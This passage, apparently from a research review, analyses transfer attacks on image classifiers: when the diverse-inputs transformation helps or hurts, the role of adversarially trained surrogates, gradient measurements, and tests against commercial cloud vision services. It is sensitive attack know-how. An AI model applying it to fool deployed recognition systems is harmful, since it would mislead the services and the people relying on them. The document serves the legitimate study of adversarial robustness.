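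In the 2023 benchmark by Yu and colleagues, DI improved transfer most when the surrogate and target belonged to the same family. Jiang and Chen's first table has no such pattern when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. The gains on the two transformers (14.3 and 13.2) are close to those on the two convolutional networks (14.6 and 16.3). Jiang and Chen don't break down ViT-B/16's gain by target, so their results can't confirm or rule out a family effect when it is the surrogate.

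In both studies that tested many surrogates, the gain was smallest when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. This was true of the best combination of transformations in TA-Bench and of DI here. The early papers relied heavily on Inception-v3 and related networks, so for DI at least, their choice of surrogate probably didn't exaggerate the gain compared with other standard networks.

All this concerns DI. Other transformations may be less stable even among standard surrogates, as brightness scaling was in TA-Bench.

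### How much adversarial training reverses the gain

A robust network can differ from a standard one in many ways besides robustness. To isolate the strength of adversarial training, Jiang and Chen used six public ResNet-50s trained with perturbations of different sizes, from none to 8/255. They kept the attack's perturbation budget at 16/255 and tested on 500 images.

| Training strength | Swin-B: success without DI (%) | Swin-B: DI's gain | ViT-B: success without DI (%) | ViT-B: DI's gain |
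|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | +13.0 | 34.4 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | −5.5 | 91.8 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | −6.9 | 90.0 | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | −12.5 | 87.8 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | −10.9 | 78.8 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | −6.6 | 62.6 | −9.7 |

When the target is Swin-B, training the surrogate against changes of half a brightness level (0.5/255) turns a gain of 13.0 points into a loss of 5.5. When the target is ViT-B, the same training removes the gain, but a clear loss appears only at 2/255. The point at which the gain becomes a loss therefore depends on the target, and Jiang and Chen conclude only that it is at or below 2/255.

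The last row is another reason to reject a ceiling effect as the explanation. Without DI, the most strongly trained network transfers to Swin-B about as well as the standard one, at 44.4% against 41.2%. Adding DI lowers the strongly trained network's success by 6.6 points but raises the standard network's by 13.0.

In the columns without DI, replacing the standard ResNet-50 with the one trained at 0.5/255 raises success on Swin-B by 47.2 points, more than three times what DI adds with the standard network. Jiang and Chen note that earlier work, including Springer and colleagues' 2021 work on targeted attacks, had already found this peak at low robustness. An attacker who can choose a slightly robust surrogate has less need for DI, and would do better without it on some targets.

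Jiang and Chen tested five robust surrogates from four training recipes against Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. DI reduced transfer on every surrogate-target pair, so the loss isn't specific to ResNet-50 or to one way of doing adversarial training. The size of the loss seems to depend on architecture. DI reduced transfer by 10.9 to 18.7 points from the two robust ResNet-50s, and by 4.5 to 7.1 points from the other three surrogates (a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers). The main comparison used a ResNet-50, so its average loss of 10.3 points may be near the high end for robust ImageNet surrogates.

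DI improves transfer across architectures only when the surrogate had ordinary training. With robust surrogates the effect reverses, which Jiang and Chen attribute to the steadier gradients of these networks.

Another possible explanation is that DI's effect depends on whether the surrogate and target share an architecture. Jiang and Chen checked this with pairs of ResNet-50s. DI lowered success from 88.8% to 77.2%, a loss of 11.6 points, when the surrogate was a robust ResNet-50 (trained at 2/255) and the target was a standard one. DI lowered the same surrogate's success on Swin-B by 12.5 points, so sharing an architecture makes practically no difference to the harm. The control doesn't include two different standard ResNet-50s, so it can't show whether sharing an architecture increases DI's benefit.

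### Robust targets and small images

The same control also tested attacks from a standard ResNet-50 on two robust ones. DI raised success from 37.4% to 38.7% on the first and from 34.0% to 35.1% on the second. The targets make most of these errors without any attack. In a separate measurement on 500 unaltered images, the first misclassified 35% and the second 29%, so the attack caused few new errors with or without DI. DI's gain was also small, at 0.8 points, on the adversarially trained target in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

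DI thus makes little difference when attacks are transferred from a standard surrogate to a robust target. This makes Jiang and Chen's results on smaller images harder to interpret, because the kind of target changes along with the image size.

The CIFAR-10 attack used images 32 pixels wide in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. DI at probability 0.5 improved transfer from four standard surrogates by 2.1 to 3.9 points and reduced it from two robust ones by 3.6 and 4.3 points. These effects have the same signs as those on ImageNet but are several times smaller.

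A larger test on CIFAR-10 weakens the case that DI generally improves transfer from standard surrogates. It used thirteen surrogates, one standard target and a DI probability of 0.8. DI reduced transfer from all nine robust surrogates, by 4.2 to 10.0 points. For the four standard surrogates, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.6, with an average loss of 0.7. Attacks from three of the four already fooled the target about 90% of the time or more without DI, which left little room for a gain. ResNet-50 showed a loss of 1.2 points over all images but a gain of 0.3 over images that both networks classified correctly.

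The amount of resizing also mattered. When Jiang and Chen let DI shrink the picture to as little as 60% of its width, transfer fell for all thirteen surrogates, including the standard ones. A poorly chosen setting can therefore reverse DI's gain even if the surrogate's training stays the same. Transfer from the robust surrogates fell at every setting, even when DI shrank the picture by at most one pixel.

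On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 categories, the reversal nearly disappears. Jiang and Chen had preregistered this dataset as a test of scope. DI's effect ranged from −0.1 to +1.5 points across one standard and six robust surrogates. Three of the robust surrogates had small gains whose intervals excluded zero, and the largest of these gains exceeded the standard surrogate's.

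Low resolution is one possible cause, because a picture 32 pixels wide has little fine detail for resizing to distort. Another is that every CIFAR-100 target was adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, one robust surrogate lost 6.8 points on a standard VGG-16 but gained 0.1 on a robust target, so the harm can disappear just because the target is robust. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the two explanations. Attacking standard CIFAR-100 networks from the same robust surrogates would separate them. A loss of several points would suggest that the robust targets were the cause, and no loss would suggest that the images or the dataset were.

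### Does the reversal extend to other attacks?

Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten attacks, using 1,000 images, the same two ResNet-50s as surrogates and Swin-B as the target. Wang and colleagues classify only four of the ten (Admix, SSA, SIA and BSR) as input-transformation attacks. The other six compute or accumulate gradients differently.

| Attack | Robust surrogate: success without DI (%) | Change with DI | Standard surrogate: success without DI (%) | Change with DI |
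|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.2 | −1.7 | 23.9 | +0.2 |
| NI-FGSM | 30.7 | −0.7 | 23.2 | +0.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 42.6 | −0.6 | 22.8 | +1.9 |
| Admix | 44.3 | −3.2 | 25.6 | +1.7 |
| SSA | 41.8 | −15.6 | 22.9 | −0.6 |
| SIA | 46.1 | −5.6 | 25.2 | +1.1 |
| GRA | 37.2 | −0.6 | 22.6 | +1.0 |
| PGN | 33.9 | −1.8 | 21.8 | +1.5 |
| BSR | 41.2 | −5.1 | 25.5 | +0.4 |
| AdaMSI | 43.1 | −1.8 | 23.7 | +0.4 |

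DI lowers the transfer success of all ten attacks from the robust surrogate and raises it for nine of the ten from the standard one. Because the attacks are similar and share images and networks, Jiang and Chen estimate that the ten results provide only about as much information as four or five independent ones. Over images that both networks classified correctly, DI's pooled effect is −3.9 points from the robust surrogate and +0.8 from the standard one. Against ConvNeXt-B, the corresponding effects are −6.3 and +1.4 points. Many of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from zero, but the directions of the pooled effects are fairly certain.

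The panel tests whether DI helps when added to another attack. It doesn't directly test whether the effect of Admix or SIA also reverses when the surrogate changes, which would require comparing each attack with MI-FGSM from both surrogates. In that comparison, SIA gains 3.9 points from the robust surrogate and 1.3 from the standard one, while BSR loses 1.0 from the robust surrogate and gains 1.6 from the standard one. These differences are small, and the standard surrogate's scores have a more serious problem, discussed below.

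The evidence for SSA is better, though indirect. In a separate experiment on 500 images, Jiang and Chen ran SSA with 20 random copies per step and no DI. Success on Swin-B was 73.8% from the standard ResNet-50 and 54.1% from the robust one. Elsewhere they report MI-FGSM results for the same networks and number of images, with 41.2% success from the standard surrogate and 67.6% from the robust one. If the runs are comparable, SSA raises success over MI-FGSM by about 33 points from the standard surrogate and lowers it by about 13 from the robust one, which would be a larger reversal than DI's. Jiang and Chen don't make this comparison and warn against comparing absolute success rates across tables, so the reversal needs a direct test.

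TIM's gradient blurring also weakens attacks from the robust surrogate, lowering their success rate on Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%. But in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, TIM also lowered the success rate on Swin with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so it may reduce transfer to this kind of target however the surrogate was trained.

Some combinations of transformations may still help a robust surrogate. The best combination in TA-Bench slightly raised the success of attacks from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but momentum alone could explain the increase. OPS had no advantage over PGD among the robust classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, but the targets were also robust. The reversal is well established for DI and plausible for SSA. For SIA, Admix, BSR and OPS, the evidence is too weak to show whether the gain reverses or only shrinks.

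### The panel disagrees with the benchmark

With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SIA beats MI-FGSM by 55.5 points on Swin in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but by only 1.3 points in the ten-attack panel. If the panel's result is right, most of the progress in the benchmark's table doesn't carry over to another test with nominally the same surrogate and a similar target.

The MI-FGSM scores in the panel (23.9%) and the benchmark (28.1%) are similar but probably measure different things. Jiang and Chen used ordinary ImageNet validation images, and Swin-B misclassified 18.2% of a 500-image sample before any attack. If that rate also holds for the panel's images, MI-FGSM fooled Swin-B on only about 7% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and SIA on about 9%. The benchmark used a different set of 1,000 photographs, on which Swin's error rate was only 15.7% even after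 I-FGSM. There, MI-FGSM must have fooled Swin on at least about 15% of the images it still classified correctly after I-FGSM. All the panel's attacks from the standard surrogate, including the baseline, were therefore weak.

A smaller effective perturbation doesn't explain this weakness well, because DI gained 14.6 points from the standard surrogate in Jiang and Chen's main set-up even with a budget of 4/255. A mismatch in pre-processing, such as giving the surrogate pixel values on the wrong scale, could weaken every attack, but nothing in the paper shows that this caused the low scores.

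Their appendix doesn't explain the disagreement, and the cause remains unknown. The appendix states that the panel's attacks ran with the library's default settings apart from DI's probability, but it doesn't list those defaults or discuss SIA's small lead. The benchmark appeared four months earlier, so it couldn't address the disagreement. None of its stated settings (a budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255 and images resized to 224 pixels) is an obvious cause, and the settings of individual attacks are given only in its code library.

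The separate SSA run gives some reason to trust the benchmark more than the panel, because its success rate on Swin-B is close to the benchmark's and far from the panel's. Rerunning MI-FGSM and SIA in both libraries with the same weights, images and pre-processing would probably locate the problem quickly. Until then, the panel is useful for the direction of DI's effect, but its scores are weak evidence of how much SIA or BSR improves transfer from a standard surrogate.

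### How much similar surrogates differ

Even two surrogates with the same architecture and training data can produce different results. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. They made 100 perturbations for each of 100 photographs on each surrogate, matching the attack settings across the two, and checked whether each matched pair of perturbations succeeded on the same targets.

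For untargeted attacks, the two surrogates gave the same result in 80% of cases. Most of that agreement came from cases where the attack failed with both surrogates. When Katzir and Elovici excluded perturbations that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. For targeted attacks, the same exclusion reduced agreement from 82% to 14%.

The lower figures exaggerate the disagreement, because removing joint failures removes most of the cases in which the surrogates agreed. If the excluded cases are exactly those in which both perturbations failed, the untargeted figures imply that both succeeded in about 7% of all cases and exactly one succeeded in about 20%. With unrelated surrogates that had the same success rates, both would succeed in about 3%. Perturbations from the two networks therefore succeeded together more often than expected by chance, but whether a particular perturbation transferred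 still often depended on the starting weights.

The experiment used HopSkipJump, an attack without input transformations that finds images just across the boundary between two predicted categories. A small change can reverse the prediction for such images, so small differences between networks should matter more than they do for an attack that changes pixels by the full 16/255 allowed. A gain is also an average over many images, so much of this random variation should cancel out. The experiment concerns individual images, and it doesn't show how much DI's gain would change if ResNet-50 were retrained from new starting weights.

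Jiang and Chen's repeated runs don't measure this, because they change only the random resizes. Their closest comparison is between two robust ResNet-50s that different groups trained by the same method and apparently at the same strength. DI reduced transfer from these two surrogates by 12.3 and 10.9 points on Swin-B, and by 18.7 and 15.2 points on ConvNeXt-B. The differences between the two surrogates include sampling error from 500 images, and one pair of networks can't give a reliable spread. But they suggest that differences of a few points between surrogates may not mean much. The 25-point difference between DI's average effects on the standard and robust ResNet-50s is far too large to dismiss this way.

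Rankings of attacks change more easily, because the leads are often small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven gradient-based attacks from four standard convolutional surrogates. These attacks use a related form of averaging. They sample or combine gradients from points near the image, or along a path to it, instead of resizing or shuffling it. The table gives average success for four of the attacks on four non-convolutional targets (ViT-B/16, PiT-S, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP).

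| Surrogate | RAP (%) | MuMoDIG (%) | PGN (%) | AFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.0 | 40.7 | 57.9 | 63.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 33.9 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 57.4 | 60.5 |

MuMoDIG transfers better than RAP when the surrogate is either of the two Inception networks, and worse when it is either of the two ResNets. This holds for each of the four targets. All four surrogates are ordinarily trained convolutional networks, so a ranking can change even among surrogates that would be treated as interchangeable in most papers.

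AFA, the attack Zhang and colleagues propose, performs best from all four surrogates, though it computes 80 gradients per step. Its lead over PGN is more than 8 points from Inception-v4 but just over 2 from ResNet-50. Testing only from Inception-v4 would have made AFA look like a much bigger improvement over PGN than testing only from ResNet-50.

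## What gradient measurements show about the mechanism

If DI works by removing noise from the gradient, it should help most when the surrogate's gradient is noisy, which would fit its opposite effects on standard and robust surrogates. Jiang and Chen tested this by measuring the gradients. Many of their measurements use only the surrogate, so they can show how DI changes the gradient but not whether the change helps an image transfer. Showing that requires a measurement that includes a target.

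### How steady the surrogate's gradient is

Jiang and Chen measure steadiness by local gradient consistency, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly perturbed copies of it:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\left(\nabla_x L(f_s(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_s(x+\xi_k),y)\right).$$

Each $\xi_k$ changes every pixel value by a random amount of at most 1/255, and $K$ is 5. A value of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction under these changes, while a value near 0 means that its new direction is almost unrelated to the old one. The measure uses only the surrogate.

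The eight standard ImageNet networks in the main comparison score from 0.36 (Swin-B) to 0.90 (ViT-B/16), while the three robust ones score from 0.98 to 1.00. ResNet-50, the surrogate in most benchmarks, scores 0.64, the second lowest of the eight. An attack that works by removing noise could therefore look better with ResNet-50 as the surrogate than with most other standard networks.

Jiang and Chen turned the measure into a rule that switches DI off when a surrogate's average consistency is above 0.92. They fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before attacking from seven new surrogates. The rule predicted the right direction for all seven (one effect was too small to distinguish from zero), whereas their theoretical rule had been right for only two.

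But knowing how each surrogate was trained gives the same seven answers. Over 27 cases on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the consistency rule and the training label were each right 21 times. Consistency also predicts the size of the gain poorly. Among the five standard surrogates in the test, Swin-B had the lowest consistency and the largest gain, but the other four showed no clear trend.

### Does DI remove the noise?

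To measure noise removal directly, Jiang and Chen computed 20 DI gradients for each image, each with a fresh random resize, and averaged them. The variance ratio in the table is the variance of this average divided by the variance of a single ordinary gradient under tiny pixel changes. A ratio below 1 means the average is less noisy. The bias is the length of the difference between the averaged gradient and the ordinary one, divided by the length of the ordinary one. They took all these measurements on the surrogate alone, at the unaltered photograph.

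| Surrogate | Consistency | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance ratio | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | | | | |
| Swin-B | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 0.131 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 3.1 | 0.434 | 1.23 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 4.7 | 0.229 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 10.1 | 0.516 | 0.90 |
| **Adversarial training** | | | | |
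| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 (main comparison) | 0.98 | 37.3 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 (training-strength series) | 0.98 | 39.6 | 1.43 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 0.99 | 51.6 | 1.79 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 0.99 | 62.6 | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50, 0.5/255 | 0.99 | 68.6 | 3.17 | 1.03 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.00 | 815 | 11.4 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | 1.00 | 1,517 | 17.4 | 0.61 |
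| ViT-B, 8/255 | 1.00 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 |

DI reduces the variance on all six standard surrogates and increases it on eight of the nine robust ones. The average bias is similar, at 0.98 for the standard surrogates and 0.85 for the robust ones. The noise-removal explanation predicts this pattern. The increases in variance arise because the random resizing adds variation of its own.

However, the result depends heavily on the number of draws. The table averages 20, while DI uses one per step. A single draw has 20 times the variance of the average, so the ratio for one draw would be 0.72 for Swin-B, about 1.1 for ResNet-50, and between 2.6 and 10.3 for the other four standard surrogates. One DI gradient is therefore noisier than one ordinary gradient on most of the networks that DI helps. Momentum averages the DI draws across steps, but it also averages the ordinary gradients when DI is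 off. The measurement supports the noise-removal explanation more strongly for attacks that use many copies than for DI as people normally run it. Jiang and Chen claim only that the measurement describes the gradients of the two groups, not that it explains the attack's outcome.

The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's overall length has no effect and noise matters only relative to the signal. On ViT-B/16, averaging 20 draws halves the variance, but the constants Jiang and Chen report imply that it also cuts the gradient's squared length to about a quarter. That would leave more noise relative to the signal than before, yet DI still improves transfer from this model.

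When a surrogate is noisy, the measured bias also includes the effect of removing noise, because the ordinary gradient used for comparison contains that noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, as on ResNet-50, perfect noise removal would produce a bias of about 0.71. Similar bias in the two groups therefore doesn't mean that resizing rotates the underlying signal by similar amounts. It may rotate the signal less on standard surrogates than the table suggests.

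The ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of 8/255 is the exception among the robust surrogates. Its gradient is about as noisy as a standard network's, and DI reduces the gradient's variance to 0.027 of the original. Based on these measurements, DI should help, but it lowers attack success on both Swin-B and ViT-B. The consistency rule also fails for this surrogate, because its value of 0.80 is below the threshold.

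Jiang and Chen suspect that this network was too small for such strong training. Its accuracy on ordinary images is only 54.5%, compared with 76.1% for the standard version, and a ViT-B trained at the same strength has a very steady gradient. The network's size might explain its noisy gradient, but it doesn't explain why DI does harm. They suggest that resizing may turn the network's signal away from the direction in which the targets are vulnerable, but they haven't measured this.

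One network isn't enough to overturn the explanation, but this one is informative because it has only one of two properties that nearly always occur together, adversarial training and steady gradients. DI's effect here matches what the network's training would predict rather than what its gradient noise would predict, which suggests that adversarial training changes something else that matters for DI.

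### Resizing and shifting have different effects

Jiang and Chen ran the attack with DI's resizing alone, with the shift from its random padding alone, with both, and with neither, to separate the two effects. They used two standard and four robust surrogates, three targets and 1,000 images. The experiment provides direct evidence about transfer because it measures success on the targets.

| Surrogates | Neither (%) | Resizing only (%) | Shifting only (%) | Both (%) |
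|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Robust | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

Resizing lowers success from robust surrogates by 9.7 points, and shifting lowers it by 2.3. From standard surrogates, resizing adds 4.4 points and shifting adds 8.5. Each figure is an average over runs with and without the other change. Resizing therefore causes most of DI's harm with robust surrogates, and shifting provides about two-thirds of its benefit with standard ones. An attack that only shifted the image would keep most of that benefit and lower success from robust surrogates only slightly.

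This fits part of the noise-removal account rather well. Small shifts in random directions roughly cancel, so averaging over them should reduce noise without much bias, whereas resizing changes the image more systematically. The experiment had to use a version of DI that enlarges the image, because shrinking an image and padding it back always shifts it somewhat. The usual shrinking version did less harm to the same robust surrogates (9.1 points compared with 14.2), so the exact split may differ for ordinary DI.

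A smaller experiment suggests that the harm probably comes mainly from a consistent change in the gradient's direction, rather than from the extra randomness of using one draw. With SSA as the base attack and the gradient averaged over 20 draws at every step, resizing still lowered the success rate for transfer from the robust ResNet-50 to Swin-B, from 54.1% to 44.5%. Shifting lowered it only to 51.7%. If randomness were the main cause, averaging 20 draws should have removed most of the harm.

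The resizing method also matters. Jiang and Chen compared bilinear interpolation, which DI normally uses, with bicubic interpolation, which preserves more fine detail. On the robust ResNet-50, bicubic interpolation cut DI's average loss across four targets from 10.4 points to 5.1. On the standard ResNet-50, it reduced DI's gain only from 14.9 points to 13.3. They conclude that the harm comes from the blurring that resizing causes. This is plausible, but robust networks' gradients contain less fine detail, so blurring might be expected to change them less.

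### Does DI bring the gradient closer to the target's?

Removing noise from the surrogate's gradient helps transfer only if the target's gradient shares what remains. To check this, Jiang and Chen measured how much DI changed the cosine similarity between the signs of the surrogate's gradient and those of the target's. They used 500 images with 20 DI draws per image, and paired each of four surrogates (one standard, three robust) with three targets.

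With the standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI raised the cosine by an average of 0.0053, and the increase was clear for all three targets. With the robust surrogates, DI lowered the cosine by an average of 0.0004. The cosine fell for eight of those nine pairs, but only two of the changes were clearly different from zero.

These changes are tiny. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so an increase of 0.0053 means the two gradients agree in sign on about 400 more of them. The decrease of 0.0004 from the robust surrogates is about 30 values. A small change could still matter, because gradients from different architectures may have little in common and the attack's effect adds up over all the pixels. But Jiang and Chen don't treat the decrease as an explanation for a loss of ten points or more.

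The change in alignment also did not predict which images DI affects. Of 311 images that both the robust ResNet-50 and Swin-B classified correctly, DI turned 18.5% from successes into failures. Those images had nearly the same change in alignment as the rest, and the correlation between the change and the outcome was 0.02.

Jiang and Chen first measured that alignment at the original photograph, but the attack takes ten steps away from it, so they repeated the measurement at every step for eight surrogate-target pairs. In all eight, whether DI raised or lowered transfer, it changed the average alignment along the path in the same direction.

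For individual images, the link was real but weak. The table gives the correlation between each measure and whether DI changed the image's outcome.

| Measure | Pairs with a significant link | Median correlation (absolute) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at the original photograph | 0 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Average alignment along the path | 8 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Target's loss, summed along the path | 7 of 8 | 0.20 |
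| Target's margin, summed along the path | 8 of 8 | 0.34 |

The margin measures how close the target is to changing its answer, and its correlation of 0.34 corresponds to about 12% of the variation between images. Some of that correlation is almost automatic, because an attack that keeps the target close to an error while it runs is more likely to cause one by the end. Alignment, which measures how well the surrogate's gradient matches the target's, is the better test of the mechanism, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. These results are the best direct evidence that DI works by changing alignment, but they leave most of the variation between images unexplained.

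### A failed prediction about SSA

Of the ten attacks Jiang and Chen tested, SSA lost the most from adding DI on the robust surrogate. They suspected that SSA's changes to an image's spatial frequencies act as a smoothing filter, which would make the gradient steadier and leave DI even less noise to remove. Before measuring gradient consistency, they recorded their prediction that SSA would raise it and that attacks which rearrange or mix images would not.

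The measure was the share of the gradient's average squared length that is signal rather than noise, computed on the surrogate alone. On the robust ResNet-50, this share was 0.974 without any transformation. Admix lowered it to 0.583, BSR to 0.278, SIA to 0.266, and SSA to between 0.133 and 0.418, depending on how strongly SSA altered the frequencies. The share fell in all 24 combinations of three surrogates and eight transformation set-ups.

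So the smoothing explanation for SSA is wrong, and Jiang and Chen don't explain SSA's interaction with DI. In the February 2026 benchmark, SIA and BSR greatly improve transfer from a standard ResNet-50, yet they make that network's gradient estimates less consistent, so their advantage can't come from making each gradient steadier. It may appear only after the attack averages over many copies, or it may come from directions that the surrogate's ordinary gradient lacks.

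### Fine detail, features and attention

Transformations may also change which kinds of pattern the perturbation contains. In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) measured the ratio of a gradient's energy in high spatial frequencies, which correspond to fine texture, to its energy in low ones, which correspond to broad shapes. The ratio was 1.75 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, a transformer. They argue that an attack on a convolutional network puts too much of its perturbation into textures that a transformer largely ignores.

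ViT-B/16 was also one of their targets, so this measurement isn't limited to the surrogate. But they measured each network separately. Two gradients can have the same balance of frequencies and still point in unrelated directions, so the ratios don't show how closely the networks' gradients align.

Their attack, Season, tests the idea by splitting the gradient into a smooth part and a detailed part and giving each its own momentum. With MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, the split alone raised success on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% and left success on ResNet-101 almost unchanged. The frequency explanation predicts this result. However, Season takes a full step for each part, so it can move a pixel twice as far per iteration as MI-FGSM, which may account for some of the improvement.

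The full method, Season, helps DI much less than it helps MI-FGSM. Over five convolutional surrogates and two budgets, adding Season to MI-FGSM raised average success by 0.3 to 3.6 points, while adding it to DI changed average success by between −0.6 and +1.3 points. Perhaps DI already provides most of the benefit of separating the frequencies, or perhaps it leaves less room for improvement. In the same runs, DI beat MI-FGSM from all five surrogates, by 10.7 to 16.9 points. Four of the five surrogates are also among the eight targets, which makes the exact sizes of these differences less reliable.

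Jiang and Chen's spectra, taken separately on each network, are only partly consistent with noise removal. They measured the share of the spectrum, on a logarithmic scale, in the upper half of the frequency range. This share ranges from 0.37 to 0.57 for standard networks and from 0.17 to 0.35 for robust ones. ViT-B/16, at 0.37, is closer to the robust networks than to ResNet-50, at 0.55, but DI still helps it. In their only comparison with and without DI, the share stayed at 0.475 for a standard ResNet-18 and fell from 0.308 to 0.288 for a robust network. If DI worked mainly by removing high-frequency noise from standard gradients, the standard network's share should have fallen instead.

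Other researchers explain transfer by the image regions each network uses. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) gives the example of a snake photograph that ResNet-18 and Swin classify identically, although ResNet-18 relies on the belly and Swin on the head and tail. On this view, a transformation helps by spreading the perturbation over more of the regions that different networks use. The comparison includes a likely target as well as a surrogate, but a difference in the regions they use doesn't by itself show that covering more regions improves transfer.

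*Defense That Attacks* (2025) applies a similar idea to robust surrogates. It uses integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, and concludes that adversarially trained networks rely on more general features. Perturbations aimed at those features would affect many targets. This could explain why attacks from robust surrogates transfer so well without DI, even if the surrogates' gradients aren't steady. But it doesn't by itself explain why resizing weakens those attacks.

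### A flat loss surface can mislead

Averaging gradients from nearby images also tends to move an adversarial image into a flat region, where small changes to the image barely affect the surrogate's loss. Many attacks are designed to find such regions, and Wang and colleagues note in their benchmark that this tends to improve transfer. The usual explanation is that a small difference between surrogate and target is less likely to undo an attack that also works on nearby images.

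Zhang and colleagues distinguish flatness of the loss, measured by the largest change in the loss within a small radius, from flatness of the gradient, measured by the largest gradient length within that radius. They argue that an attack that checks only one of these may settle in an area that looks flat but has sharp changes close by. Their attack, AFA, penalises both quantities.

Their evidence for the flatness itself comes from the surrogate, Inception-v3. They plot its loss around a few adversarial images along two random directions, and the peaks are flatter for AFA's images than for those made by competing attacks. A few two-dimensional slices can easily miss a sharp direction among the hundreds of thousands that an image has. The paper also shows that targets with a more favourable loss for the attacker are fooled more often, but this is weak evidence of flatness because the loss and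 the success rate both measure how badly the target does.

Their theoretical bound, like the one from Zheng and colleagues, has a separate term for the difference between surrogate and target, which flatness on the surrogate does not reduce. A direct test would measure flatness on both models for the same images and check which measurement predicts success.

Zhang and colleagues' transfer results suggest that much of AFA's success comes from averaging gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a momentum attack that averaged the gradient over 20 randomly chosen nearby points, with no flatness term, fooled ViT-B/16 on 46.0% of images. RAP, which explicitly seeks a flat loss, fooled it on 23.7%. Adding AFA's flatness terms to the average raised success to 54.3%, but they require four gradients at each point instead of one, so some of the gain of 8.3 percentage points may come from the extra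 computation.

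## What tests on commercial services and vision-language models add

Most targets so far have been public networks trained on ImageNet, like their surrogates. A company that sells image recognition usually doesn't disclose its network's architecture or training data, and it may resize or compress each picture before passing it to the network. If a transformation helps only because the surrogate and target learned from the same photographs, its gain should shrink on a commercial service.

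Suya and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker can query the target and how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data. They list the input-transformation attacks they surveyed under complete overlap, the most favourable case for the attacker. They consider no overlap closest to real services, although a company that also trains on public collections would create partial overlap. They also cite evidence that attacks succeed much less often without high overlap.

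### Four cloud services in 2022

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet categories and classifying people's gender, with 200 photographs for each task. The surrogates were ResNets of three depths, a VGG-16 and an Inception-v3. The team also varied whether the ResNets were pretrained on all of ImageNet and whether they were trained on ordinary, augmented or adversarial images.

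None of the nine attacks transforms the input, so the study can't measure how much a transformation improves transfer. It does show whether earlier laboratory findings about transfer hold on commercial services.

| Earlier laboratory finding | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly failed: on average, 3% to 10% of images received the surrogate's wrong label |
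| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed: VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs by about 8 points |
| VGG surrogates transfer widely, and others mostly within their own family | Failed: no architecture was consistently best |

These services return several labels from their own vocabularies, such as "sports" for a picture of a baseball, so Mao and colleagues matched labels to the original categories by hand. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if no sufficiently confident label fitted the original category. Average success on the object task ranged from 6% to 23% across the four services. These rates include any images that a service would have misclassified without an attack.

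The one-step attack FGSM beat the iterative PGD by 7.0 points with ResNet surrogates, but this may partly reflect the size of its perturbations. Across the attacks, the total change to the image correlated with success at more than 0.8. The team also tried random patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by a tenth of its range (about 25/255), drawing up to 1,000 until one fooled the surrogate. These patterns used no gradients, yet they succeeded on 17% to 39% of images and beat the average attack on every service. The comparison favours the random patterns, because some of the nine attacks deliberately make small changes. Even so, a test of a transformation on such a service needs a control that changes the image by the same amount.

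The surrogate's training seemed to matter little. Pretraining lowered untargeted success on the object task by 1.8 points, and adversarial training raised it by 1.0, a far smaller gain than robust surrogates showed in Jiang and Chen's tests. But Mao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their pretrained object classifiers, so adversarial training couldn't change the features those networks had already learned.

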